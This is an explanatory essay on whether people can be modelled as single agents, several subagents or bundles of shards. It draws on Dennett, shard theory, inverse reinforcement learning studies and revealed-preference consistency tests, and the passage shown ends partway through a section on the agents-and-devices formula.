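# Modelling humans as weak agents, and where to draw the agent's boundary inside a person

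## What does it mean to call a person a weak agent?

An agent is a system that someone describes as choosing its actions because of what it believes and wants. A woman who takes an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry is an agent. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use the idea, and people are its central example.

A "weak agent" is, roughly, a system that only partly fits the description of an agent. People qualify because they make resolutions on Sunday and break them on Monday, cannot say which of two jobs they would rather have, and run on habit for a good part of an ordinary day. One response is to keep modelling a person as a single decision-maker and accept the errors. Another is to divide the person into several decision-makers who want different things and bargain with one another. A third is to drop the decision-maker and describe a bundle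 of learned habits. The choice matters in practice because anyone who tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, or to predict how they will respond to others, must first decide who or what is doing the wanting.

Mara, an invented commuter, can walk to work by two routes. Route A passes a bakery, while Route B is slower but avoids it. When she chooses the evening before, she picks B 7 times in 10. When she passes the bakery, she buys a doughnut 8 times in 10, though she says she would rather not eat them. If she always follows the route she picked, over 100 working days she passes the bakery 30 times and buys 24 doughnuts.

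### Prediction as the test of agency

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) tied agency to prediction and distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses the system's constitution and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

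Dennett adds rules for ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality. The observer credits the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer then ascribes the basic desires (food, comfort, survival, the absence of pain), along with desires for whatever the system believes to be a means to them. The observer assumes the system is perfectly rational at first and revises this downwards as needed. The observer can also ascribe false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each of these needs a special explanation.

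If correct predictions were enough, this test could count anything as an agent. Dennett pointed out that the lectern in his lecture room could pass for a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He rules the lectern out because the ascription adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to match. Treating a chess computer as an agent does add predictive power. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, so an observer who assumes the computer is trying to win can rule out most of them without knowing anything about its circuits.

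On Dennett's account, an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, so agency is not merely a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern is real, and an observer needs the language of belief and desire to describe it.

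The pattern is incomplete in people. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive herself, the method gives no stable answer about what she believes and wants, and Dennett thinks that in such cases there is no fact of the matter. Two rival readings of one person may even be about equally good, and better than any other. But he thought the possibility of radically different, equally good readings was negligible in practice for human beings, because richer systems allow fewer readings. A thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate a water tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its internal states to heat. As it gains eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other readings fit. This is a good argument about readings of the whole person, but an observer who may also divide the person into parts has many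 more readings to choose from.

An agent description can also work in one setting and fail in another. *Humans aren't agents*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, returns to the thermostat, which someone might describe as wanting the whole house at the temperature on the dial. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to clear them, and it now behaves as though it wanted only the downstairs warm. The observer can repair the description by making it more and more mechanical, until the word "want" is no longer needed. The domain of validity of a description of someone's preferences is the range of situations in which one can rely on it. The essay denies that humans are agents in any deeper sense than the thermostat is, but a reader's comment beneath it gives a reason to keep the agent description anyway. By assuming that Garry Kasparov wants to win,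 anyone can predict that he will beat a random opponent at chess, even without being able to foresee his moves.

Some writers prefer to define an agent by its internal structure. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture. Under such a definition, successful prediction is at most evidence that a person is an agent. By contrast, *Agency is not a natural kind*, another forum essay, treats agency as a useful summary of many facts about how a system decides, with no sharp natural boundary. The predictive definition has one clear advantage for questions about the parts of a person, because we can ask whether a part behaves like an agent without first locating it in the brain.

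### Weak in what respect?

"Weak agent" has no settled definition, and the nearest established phrase is about software. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 2009), a computer science survey first printed in 1995, distinguishes a weak notion of agency from a strong one. A program satisfies the weak notion if it runs without direct intervention, exchanges messages with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The strong notion, set out in the section *A Stronger Notion of Agency* (1994), adds that the designers describe or build the program in terms that normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. "Weak" in that survey means undemanding, and Mara satisfies all four conditions, as does nearly every other adult. Calling her a weak agent instead means that the full description, including beliefs and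 desires, fits her badly in some respect, which can happen in three ways.

A person's choices may be only roughly consistent. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on how a divided mind can act as one (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement), offers a usable standard, under which someone is coherent if she switches to a better strategy for reaching her goals when she becomes aware of one. A man who hates being late and knows that the train is quicker, but still drives most mornings, falls short of this standard on those mornings, though he may meet it in the rest of his life. A stricter ideal is the maximiser of expected utility, who weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and always takes the option with the highest total. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* claims that neither humans nor any other animals are coherent in this stricter sense.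 Even if that is right, how often and how far people depart from the ideal remains open, and someone who rarely departs from it is a much better candidate for an agent than someone who does so daily.

An agent can also be weak because its preferences leave some options unranked. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes an eater who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, she keeps whichever she already has. Suppose she would still refuse to swap in either direction if offered a small payment. Then no utility function, which gives each option a number and preferred options higher numbers, can describe her. If the two toppings had different numbers, she would swap the lower for the higher without payment, and if they had the same number, she would swap for the payment. Yet she need not be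 making a mistake, because she never trades in a circle and so nobody can take her money through a series of swaps.

The remaining sense concerns how much an observer gains by using an agent model at all. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes a passage in which Dennett asks for more than successful prediction and requires the intentional stance to be the way in which the system's behaviour is "most efficiently predicted". An agent model can therefore be compared with a simpler one. For Mara, the simpler model is a table of two habits, taking route B in the evening with probability 0.7 and buying a doughnut at the bakery with probability 0.8. Always guessing the likelier outcome is right on 70 per cent of evenings and 80 per cent of bakery visits. A model of Mara as an agent who simply wants to avoid doughnuts predicts route B every evening and no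 purchase ever, which is right 70 per cent and 20 per cent of the time. For an agent who simply wants doughnuts, the scores are 30 and 80 per cent.

Neither of these crude agent models predicts Mara's route better than the table does, though a subtler one might, and its advantage is more likely to show in circumstances the table doesn't cover. If the bakery closed for a month, the table would still predict route B on 7 evenings in 10, but someone who thought Mara was avoiding doughnuts would expect her to switch to route A, which is quicker. If treating Mara as an agent improves predictions in cases like this, but only slightly, she is a weak agent in the predictive sense.

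A person can be weak in one of these respects but not in the others. The pizza eater leaves two options unranked, but her choices are consistent, and anyone who knows her rule can predict them exactly. People in general may be less consistent. A reader commenting on *Agency is not a natural kind* suggests that a utility function fitted to a person's actual behaviour would be extremely complex. The reader adds that in places it would either lack a clear ranking or expose the person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

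### Parts of a person, and the lines between them

Much of the vocabulary in arguments about divided people comes from machine learning. A policy is the complete rule for what a system does in each situation. A driver's policy includes what she would do at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, even if she never meets one. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much the observer thinks the agent wants it, say 5 for coffee and 3 for tea. The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. If two shoppers are equally keen to save money, but one compares prices and the other grabs the nearest packet, they have the same reward function but different planners.

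There are two main terms for the parts themselves. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that certain situations activate, like the urge to reach for the phone whenever a queue forms. It need not plan or anticipate what other parts will do. The term comes from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, which traces such influences to past rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) repeats an example in which a friend's smile is rewarding, so the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up, carry more weight on later occasions. A subagent is a part that the observer describes as an agent in its own right, and it may respond to what other parts are going to do. For example, an observer might use subagents to describe a smoker who hides her cigarettes in the morning from the self who will want them at night.

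A hybrid system contains both shards and subagents. For example, a dieter might reach for the crisps without thinking whenever the television is on, and also bargain with himself over whether tomorrow's run has earned him a dessert. The difference between a shard and a subagent may be one of degree, since *Shard Theory*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, allows that some shards are sophisticated enough for an observer to model them as negotiating with one another.

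Describing a person as an agent requires deciding which parts and processes belong to the agent and which belong to its environment. This division is the agent's boundary. A hiker who treats her hunger like the weather, as something to pack for, has placed it outside the boundary. A decomposition goes further by dividing the whole person into parts, some of them agent-like, and giving each a role. For example, a saver might speak of a planner who set up the standing order and an impulse that spends whatever is left.

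Such divisions usually involve free parameters, which are choices that the modeller must make and that the observed facts do not settle. For example, if four members of a family share a bank account, the bank can count them as one customer or four, and it cannot find out which is correct by studying the account further. A comment on *Humans aren't agents* applies this point to introspection. There is no orb inside the skull that does the introspecting, so any division of human cognition into parts is an abstraction with its own free parameters.

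### Who chooses Mara's route?

At least three candidates for the agent fit inside Mara's walk to work.

The most familiar boundary is the one around the whole person. If it encloses all of Mara, her choice of route in the evening and her purchase at the counter are both her actions, and the observer has to explain both. Perhaps she wants doughnuts a little and her health more, but fails to act on the stronger desire, or perhaps what she wants changes between the evening and the morning. Her remark that she would rather not eat them is evidence of what she wants, though Dennett gives a reason to treat it with care. Putting a desire into words pushes people to declare something more definite than what they felt, and they then have an interest in living up to what they declared.

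Or the agent may be only the evening planner. The craving is then part of her surroundings, like the bakery and the extra length of route B. She knows that walking past the shop ends in a doughnut 8 times in 10, and she treats that figure as she would a chance of rain, so picking B is a precaution. If she takes route A, the purchase is something that happens to her rather than something she does. On this division, we need to explain why she picks A on 3 evenings in 10.

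The last candidate is a pair of players, the evening planner and a morning self who wants the doughnut. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* sketches a similar contest, in which a shard that likes doughnuts and a shard that likes being thin bid for control of the person's actions. If Mara contains two players, each can act on what it expects the other to do. The planner picks B because she expects the morning self to buy the doughnut. The morning self might linger in bed until only the quicker route will get Mara to work on time. A craving that did this would be a subagent, but if it only fired at the smell of the bakery, it would be a shard and the planner would not be facing a second player.

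## Which parts of a person act strategically, and which do not?

Pope and Turner's shard theory describes how past rewards could produce a craving like Mara's, which could then influence elaborate plans without doing any planning itself.

### How a reward becomes a shard

According to the research centre CHAI, Pope and Turner built on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and on reinforcement learning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. They assume that genes fix only what counts as rewarding, how the brain learns, and a few reactions to stimuli. A child has to learn everything else, even a tendency to listen to adults.

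Shard theory's main example is a baby who gets some juice into its mouth, more or less by accident. The sweetness triggers the brain's reward circuits, and the brain then strengthens the computations that led to the juice, such as the one that turned the sight of the pouch into a reaching movement. Those computations ran because a pouch was in view, so the strengthened versions will also run when the baby sees a pouch. After enough repetitions, the baby develops a tendency, called a juice shard, to reliably go for any pouch it sees. The same tendency is inactive when the baby is in the bath.

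An older child can also plan, using a model of the world in which there is juice in the fridge even when she can't see it. Her juice shard can now make "bids" to the planning process, pushing it in directions that have led to juice before, rather than having to work through movements directly. Suppose she once remembered drinking juice and then made a plan that took her to the fridge. The reward strengthens the remembering as well as the walking, so the memory will come back more readily the next time she is near the kitchen. The shard only repeats what has worked, even when it looks cunning, so if nothing has ever drawn her attention to the pouch in her sister's bag, the shard is no more likely to draw it there than anywhere else.

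In his 2022 overview, also titled *Shard Theory*, David Udell describes the research programme's aim as explaining how a learner's values depend on its schedule of reinforcement, meaning what earned it a reward and when. In a 2024 essay with the same title, ErisApprentice asks whether the theory is true of humans and finds its emphasis on context close to what psychologists already call conditioning. ErisApprentice objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, someone who reads that her favourite ham has caused food poisoning may go off it in every shop and kitchen at once, without having eaten a bad slice. If much human learning works like this, shards are less separate from one another than the juice story suggests.

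### Are shards small agents?

Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents. By default, a shard does no planning or search of its own. A reader asked whether this still held for a very complicated shard with a long horizon, such as one for making money on the stock market. They guessed that even the most advanced shards have no private model of the world that they can consult in relative isolation from other shards, but said they had too little evidence about advanced shards to say much more. They also wanted to stop readers from imagining a crowd of homunculi, little people inside the head who each look around and decide.

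Kaj Sotala, who wrote *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, replied that his own subagents were much the same, since they too can be idle most of the time and become active in a few situations. In his essay, subagents send competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner based partly on past rewards and partly on which subagents have predicted well. He had already distinguished goal-directed subagents from habitual ones, which mostly carry out strategies reinforced by reward. The researcher who had drawn the contrast between the two theories accepted most of this but found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since the word "agent" implies goals. Sotala said he had drifted towards "subsystem" and "part" for that reason.

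His habitual subagents are therefore the same thing as shards, and he differs there only in terminology. The claim about a shared model of the world is a substantive point of dispute. In Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy in which clients address their "parts" in turn, the parts can seem to hold different beliefs. Similarly, people who are upset find it easier to recall bad things about their lives. The neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy propose that someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves memories of how each tasted and how she felt afterwards. They hypothesize that these memories sit in separate networks, which have to take turns because only a few channels lead to the neurons that accumulate the evidence.

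One commenter concluded that each such network is both a miniature model of the world and a shard. For example, the network that links licking juice with sweetness contains nothing about when to say thank you. If this is right, shards do have private models, though very small ones. But a part that anticipates other parts needs a model that includes them, and a memory of sweetness doesn't include them.

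### Bidding for a doughnut

Neither version of the theory puts numbers on a bid. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to, calling the shard that likes doughnuts Fatman and the one that likes being thin Littleboy. The bidding power of each depends on the context:

| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
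| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

The essay leaves open how to combine contexts that occur together. Suppose the room contains a doughnut and a mirror, and there is another doughnut next door. If we add the bids, Fatman has 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 and Littleboy has 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. If we multiply them, Fatman has 50 and Littleboy has 10. If each shard controlled the next action in proportion to its bid, Fatman would be in charge 57 per cent of the time under addition and 83 per cent under multiplication.

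The rule for combining bids can also change which shard bids higher. Suppose there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two adjacent rooms. Littleboy wins by 12 to 11 if we add, and Fatman wins by 25 to 10 if we multiply. This assumes that the second doughnut counts as much as the first, which the essay describes as probably wrong. If the second doughnut counts for nothing, Littleboy wins under either rule, by 11 to 6 if we add and 10 to 5 if we multiply. So even a model with two parts and four contexts has two free parameters, one for combining bids and one for discounting repeats, and what Fatman and Littleboy like doesn't determine either of them.

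Watching more behaviour may not settle them either. If the higher bid always wins, multiplying 10, 5 and 1 picks the same winner as adding their logarithms (1, 0.7 and 0). Anyone who prefers addition can therefore keep it by replacing the numbers in the table with their logarithms.

A reader of the essay asked what, if anything, shard theory predicts, since any action could be attributed to a shard that bid for it. The answer was that a particular shard model fails if no consistent rule from contexts to bids predicts the behaviour, or if the rule merely lists every situation with the move that followed. This is a fair standard. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 kinds of room, and a model that adds or multiplies bids covers them all with a short table for each shard. If the modeller has to write a separate entry for most of the 1,024, the shards don't explain the behaviour.

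The same discussion departed somewhat from Pope and Turner's account. A commenter asked whether shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximisers of expected utility, and the reply was "Basically, yes." That effectively makes Fatman and Littleboy subagents that can plan ahead. In a kitchen with a doughnut, Littleboy loses by 10 to 1, but a mirror on the wall would make the bids equal, at 11 each by addition or 10 each by multiplication. A farsighted Littleboy would therefore get a mirror put up in advance, while the person was in an unremarkable room. The essay's text gives Littleboy slightly more power than Fatman in such a room, although its table gives them equal power. A shard as Pope and Turner describe it would hang the mirror only if hanging mirrors had been rewarded before.

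### A test for strategic parts

A part of a person acts strategically if it changes its behaviour because of what it expects another part to do. Littleboy acts strategically in hanging the mirror, because he does it in response to what he expects Fatman to do. To test whether a part acts strategically, an observer can change only what the other part is going to do, make sure the first part can find out, and see whether the first part behaves differently before the other has acted.

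Suppose Mara's doctor gives her a tablet that cuts her chance of buying a doughnut at the bakery from 0.8 to 0.1. Thinking it over one evening, she counts a doughnut as a harm of 5 and the longer walk on route B as a harm of 3. Without the tablet, the expected harm of route A is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so she picks B. With the tablet, it is only 0.5, so she picks A that same evening, before the craving has had a chance to fail. (The two routes are equally bad when the chance is 0.6.) The part of her that chooses the route passes the test. Her craving does not pass if it responds only to the smell, because then what she resolved the night before has no effect on it.

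Habits can look like strategy, so a test for strategy has to use a change that the part has not met before. A smoker who hides her cigarettes each morning may be anticipating her evening cravings, or she may once have mislaid the packet, smoked less, felt better the next day and started hiding it out of habit. If a drug took away those cravings and she knew that it would, a strategic part would leave the packet on the table on the first morning. A shard would keep hiding it until enough mornings had passed without any benefit.

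Commitments, too, can be strategic or merely routine. Suppose someone gives a friend £100, to be returned only if she finishes her thesis chapter by Friday. If she came up with the scheme herself, she is plainly acting on a forecast of her own laziness. If she has done it every month for years, she may no longer be forecasting anything and may just be following a routine. The essay on Fatman and Littleboy treats whether shards can see each other's plans and bind themselves in this way as a question for experiment, though its author is certain that they can in humans.

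Often only one of two parts acts strategically, as when Mara plans around a craving that doesn't predict what she will do. If both parts act strategically, each has to account for the other's expectations, and game theory applies to the bargaining between present and future selves.

In a mixed case, which may be the usual one, a craving that involves no foresight can set off planning that does. Say the smell of fresh bread from a neighbour's kitchen reminds Mara of last week's doughnut the evening before work. She starts planning how to get another. She thinks of an early meeting, which would justify the quicker route, and of leaving her walking shoes at the office, so that the longer route looks unattractive in the morning. The foresight comes from her ability to plan, not from the craving, and an hour later she may use the same ability to avoid doughnuts by putting the shoes back by the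 door.

A person like this is a hybrid system, and whether one of her parts counts as strategic depends on where the observer draws its boundary. The craving alone does not count as strategic, but it does if the boundary also includes the planning it has triggered. This follows naturally from shard theory, in which shards work by influencing a shared planning process.

### Managed and unmanaged subagents

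A subagent can be strategic without being a problem for the rest of the person. Some subagents are managed, meaning that another part of the person sets their task and can stop them. For example, a mild-mannered nurse might work herself into a stubborn frame of mind before a salary negotiation. During the meeting, she anticipates her habit of apologising and has a phrase ready to use instead. She drops the stubbornness when the meeting ends. An unmanaged subagent carries on after the rest of the person wants it to stop. A gambler who has sincerely decided to quit may still find himself working out how to win back last month's losses and how to stop his wife from taking his bank card.

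The nurse's stubbornness and the gambler's scheming both respond to what other parts will do, so the test for strategy doesn't distinguish them. A modeller can tell them apart by withdrawing the task and seeing whether the planning stops. A managed subagent can usually be folded into the part that manages it, much as we treat a sales clerk's actions at the till as the shop's, but an unmanaged subagent needs its own entry and reward function.

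Shards fit neither description very well, because a shard has no task that anyone could withdraw. A person can still limit a shard's influence by avoiding whatever activates it, as Mara does when she takes route B.

### Fitting behaviour with separate rewards

Experiments have quantitatively tested a simpler picture, in which the parts want different things but take no account of each other. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, cite a 2009 experiment by Gershman and colleagues in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model with separate values for the left and right hands described their choices better than one that valued the two movements as a single action. Activity in brain areas involved in learning from reward also reflected the separate values.

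Rothkopf and Ballard simulated a figure walking down a pavement, controlled by three modules, one each for staying on the path, reaching targets and avoiding obstacles. Each module gives every possible movement a value. The figure weights these values by how much each module matters, adds them up and tends to choose the movement with the highest total. Their method recovered the weights from the figure's movements alone. The weights always sum to 1, and the typical error was below 0.15 for almost every combination tried. This shows that the method can recover the weights of modules that exist, but not that people have such modules, because Rothkopf and Ballard had built these three into the figure.

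Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied a version of the method to people. Twenty-five students wearing headsets walked through a virtual room with a path, targets and obstacles. They did four walks under each of four instructions. In the model, every object has a reward, which the walker discounts once for each step of distance, and each module has its own discount factor.

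Suppose a sphere is worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.8, and a cube is worth −1 with a factor of 0.5. Going straight ahead would leave the walker two steps from the sphere and one step from the cube, for a total of 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14. Veering left would leave her three steps from each, for a total of 0.512 − 0.125 = 0.387. So she veers left, even though this leaves her further from the sphere than going straight would.

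Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's rewards and discount factors from three walks and then predicted the direction of each step in the remaining one, where the path and objects were in new places. The average errors in degrees, where a random guess would be out by about 90, were:

| Instruction | Modules with estimated rewards | Modules with rewards of 1, −1 or 0 | Model without modules |
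|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 17.9 | 17.7 | 53.9 |
| Follow the path and avoid cubes | 27.4 | 27.7 | 53.4 |
| Follow the path and collect spheres | 27.0 | 30.0 | 59.9 |
| Do all three | 27.7 | 29.8 | 51.1 |

The model with modules clearly predicts better, but part of the gap arises because the model without them is hard to fit, since it has to learn about combinations of positions from roughly 300 steps of data. In the middle column, Zhang and colleagues took the rewards straight from the instructions and estimated only the discount factors. The predictions were at most about three degrees worse, so the instructions already contained most of the information about the walkers' goals needed for the predictions.

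A different result is better evidence that the wants are separable. Zhang and colleagues took the rewards they had estimated when people were avoiding only cubes or collecting only spheres, and combined them to predict the rewards for doing everything at once. The prediction was 0.18 for spheres, 0.42 for cubes and 0.41 for the path. The estimates from the walks themselves were 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40. Being told to dodge cubes apparently does not change how much someone cares about spheres. (The rewards for objects that the instructions left out were not stable in this way.)

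But having different wants is not enough to make the three modules separate agents. The model is built so that each module responds only to its own kind of object and never adjusts to what another module will do, so all three fail the test for strategy. A single walker who wanted three things and weighed them against each other could take much the same path.

### Rewards that take turns

Other models switch between reward functions instead of adding them up. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts this approach among the most notable recent advances in inferring rewards from the behaviour of animals and people. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) applied it to the behaviour of ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze, where a single port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.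 A small neural network uses the mouse's history to estimate which of several reward functions is in force at each step. When the model had three reward functions, they appeared to correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring.

The model's score, based on the probability it assigned to the mice's actual moves in runs not used to fit it, was −0.65, where closer to zero is better. An earlier switching model scored −0.73. The fit kept improving as reward functions were added, levelling off at four, but Sheng and colleagues chose three because the maze has two obvious goals, with exploration as the third, and because the earlier work had used three. The number of parts in a mouse was again the modeller's choice, though a sensible one.

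Switching between goals is not strategic either. In a simulation, Sheng and colleagues gave a walker a hidden frustration count that goes up by one at each barrier. The chance that it abandons its goal is 15 per cent times the count, up to a maximum of 90 per cent. The walker therefore gives up because of what has already happened to it. A strategic water-seeking part would act now to keep the homing part from taking over later, but the model doesn't include that kind of action.

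Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people to model players in a public goods game as moving between a cooperative and a defecting reward function. In each round of the game, every player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so the group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. The study classed 21.4 per cent of players as Switchers, who repeatedly reverse their intention. Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games, 34 per cent in ten-round games, 10 per cent in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games.

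Hausladen and colleagues suggest that these players are trying out both strategies and would settle on one with more experience. They may be right, but the games of different lengths had different players, so the same Switchers were never observed settling down. Their inferred chance of switching was between 39 and 48 per cent a round, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and they responded only weakly to what others in the group paid in. It is hard to tell whether such a player is alternating between two intentions or has not made up her mind.

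The evidence for using two reward functions is also mixed. In the ten-round games, moving from one to two brought the largest gain in predictive fit, but it also raised the Bayesian information criterion by 75.2. This score penalises extra parameters and lower values are better, so the increase would normally favour a single reward function.

### Can anyone count the parts?

The parts of a person can be in conflict without having secrets from each other, just as chess players compete while seeing the same board. The parts need different aims and the chance for one to act before the other, as Mara in the evening can act before Mara in the morning. A sceptic could still object that several agents make a poor model of one mind, because the parts share a body and, if Pope and Turner are right, a model of the world. Rival firms can hide their costs from each other, but Mara in the evening can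 hardly bluff Mara in the morning, who remembers what she was thinking. This objection is stronger against models in which parts that are active at the same moment strike deals with one another. In those cases, a model of a single decision-maker who weighs several wants will often predict the same behaviour, as it does for the virtual walkers.

Another difficulty is that shards and subagents lie on a continuum. Suppose someone reaches for her phone without thinking, leaves it in the hall at bedtime out of a habit she once chose, and on holiday asks the hotel to keep it at reception, which she has never done before. The first looks like a shard and the last like a subagent, but the bedtime routine could pass for either. Sotala similarly concedes that "subagent" may not mark a real division in the mind and that much depends on where one draws the lines. The test for strategy can at least place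 a part on the continuum by measuring how unfamiliar a situation can become before the part stops adjusting to it, but how much adjustment makes a part a subagent is another free parameter.

Counting the parts is a bigger problem. If every memory network that favours or opposes an action is its own shard, a person contains thousands of them, and they overlap. A memory of a grandmother's apple pie belongs with hunger and with family, and perhaps with worries about sugar too. A list of a few dozen named parts would summarise thousands of partial models, and someone else could summarise them differently. Such a list can still be useful for prediction, just as forecasters track a few weather fronts and ignore individual gusts, but it doesn't establish how many parts a person has. The walkers had three modules because the experimenters set three tasks, and people given a different number of tasks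 would have had a different number of modules.

Strategic parts may be easier to keep track of than shards. If thousands of shards have to share one planning process, only a few can use it at any moment. We could then leave out most shards when predicting how Mara will try to outwit herself tomorrow, though we would still need them to predict which cake in the bakery window will catch her eye.

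## How closely does people's behaviour fit an agent model?

An observer can measure how well an agent model fits a person without first deciding how many parts the person has. Economists test whether someone's choices are consistent enough to come from a single set of preferences. AI researchers measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it has a goal. The results can differ because someone with rigid habits may choose consistently and yet be just as easy to predict without assuming she has goals.

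### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper spends 10 on apples and pears each day. On Monday, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, so she seems to prefer Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. If she always likes more fruit better than less, no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

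Economists say a shopper reveals a preference for one basket of goods over another if she buys the first when she could have afforded the second, or if a chain of such purchases links the two. Under the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, if she has revealed a preference for x over y, she must never buy y when x is strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of her purchases obeys this axiom exactly when she could have been maximising a single utility function, within her budget each time. The function can take any form, as long as she prefers more to less.

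Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly someone breaks the axiom. It shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size and counts a purchase of x as revealing a preference over y only if

e × (cost of x) ≥ cost of y,

using the prices on the day she bought x. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. When e is 0.9, the shopper has an imaginary budget of 9, which would still more than cover the basket she turned down each day, so she still contradicts herself. When e is 0.8, her budget of 8 only just covers it. That is compatible with her liking the two baskets equally, so the contradiction disappears and her index is 0.8. The contradiction could also cost her money. A trader who bought each basket on the day it cost 8, and sold it to her for 10 on the day she wanted it, would make 4 from the 20 she spends.

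In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran this test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking households of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online. For each choice, the computer drew a new budget line and the participant divided points between a blue and a red account, where points could be cheaper in one than in the other. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the participant €0.25 for each point earned in it.

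The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and their average was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5 per cent of the simulated ones did. Most people are therefore far more consistent than they would be if they chose at random. However, only 22.8 per cent never contradicted themselves, and only 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested for counting someone as a maximiser, although there is no natural cut-off.

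Younger participants scored 5.1 percentage points higher than older ones, people with high incomes 3.3 points higher than those with low incomes, more educated people 2.6 points higher than less educated people, and men 2.4 points higher than women. Choi and colleagues also found that, among households with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who ran the household's finances was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This is only a correlation, but it barely changed when they added further controls, which suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the experiment.

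### What a high score leaves open

A participant who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1 because her choices maximise the number of blue points. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points are more expensive, she could get more points at the same odds by switching to red. Twenty-nine participants almost always chose the same end of the line in this way.

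To catch mistakes of this kind, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each participant's choices with the colours swapped, then recomputed the index for all 50 choices. The index would not fall for someone who treated the two accounts alike, but the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Consistency is therefore necessary for good decisions by their standard, but not sufficient. Consistent choices can also be harmful, since a man who spends his last money on cigarettes at any price may be entirely consistent.

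Someone may also be consistent because she follows a simple rule to avoid thinking, such as always splitting the points equally. Her choices then fit a utility function for an extremely cautious person, though she may not be one. A low score is just as ambiguous, because it may come from slips of the mouse, bad arithmetic, or preferences that depend on something the experimenter hasn't recorded, such as the time of day. Mara's morning choices and evening choices might each be perfectly consistent, but pooling them could produce contradictions. The test also treats every purchase as a ranking, so it can give a misleading result for someone who leaves two options unranked.

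### Agents and devices

Consistency tests do not compare the agent model with a rival. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made such a comparison by turning Dennett's stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs directly to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The probability that a system is an agent, given what it has done, is

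P(agent) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability that the candidate agents would have acted as the system did, and D is the same average for the candidate devices. The formula gives agents and devices equal chances before any behaviour comes in. To calculate G, the observer lists possible goals, works out the best actions for each, and assumes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes an error otherwise. Every error rate ε from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely, so an agent can be clumsy.

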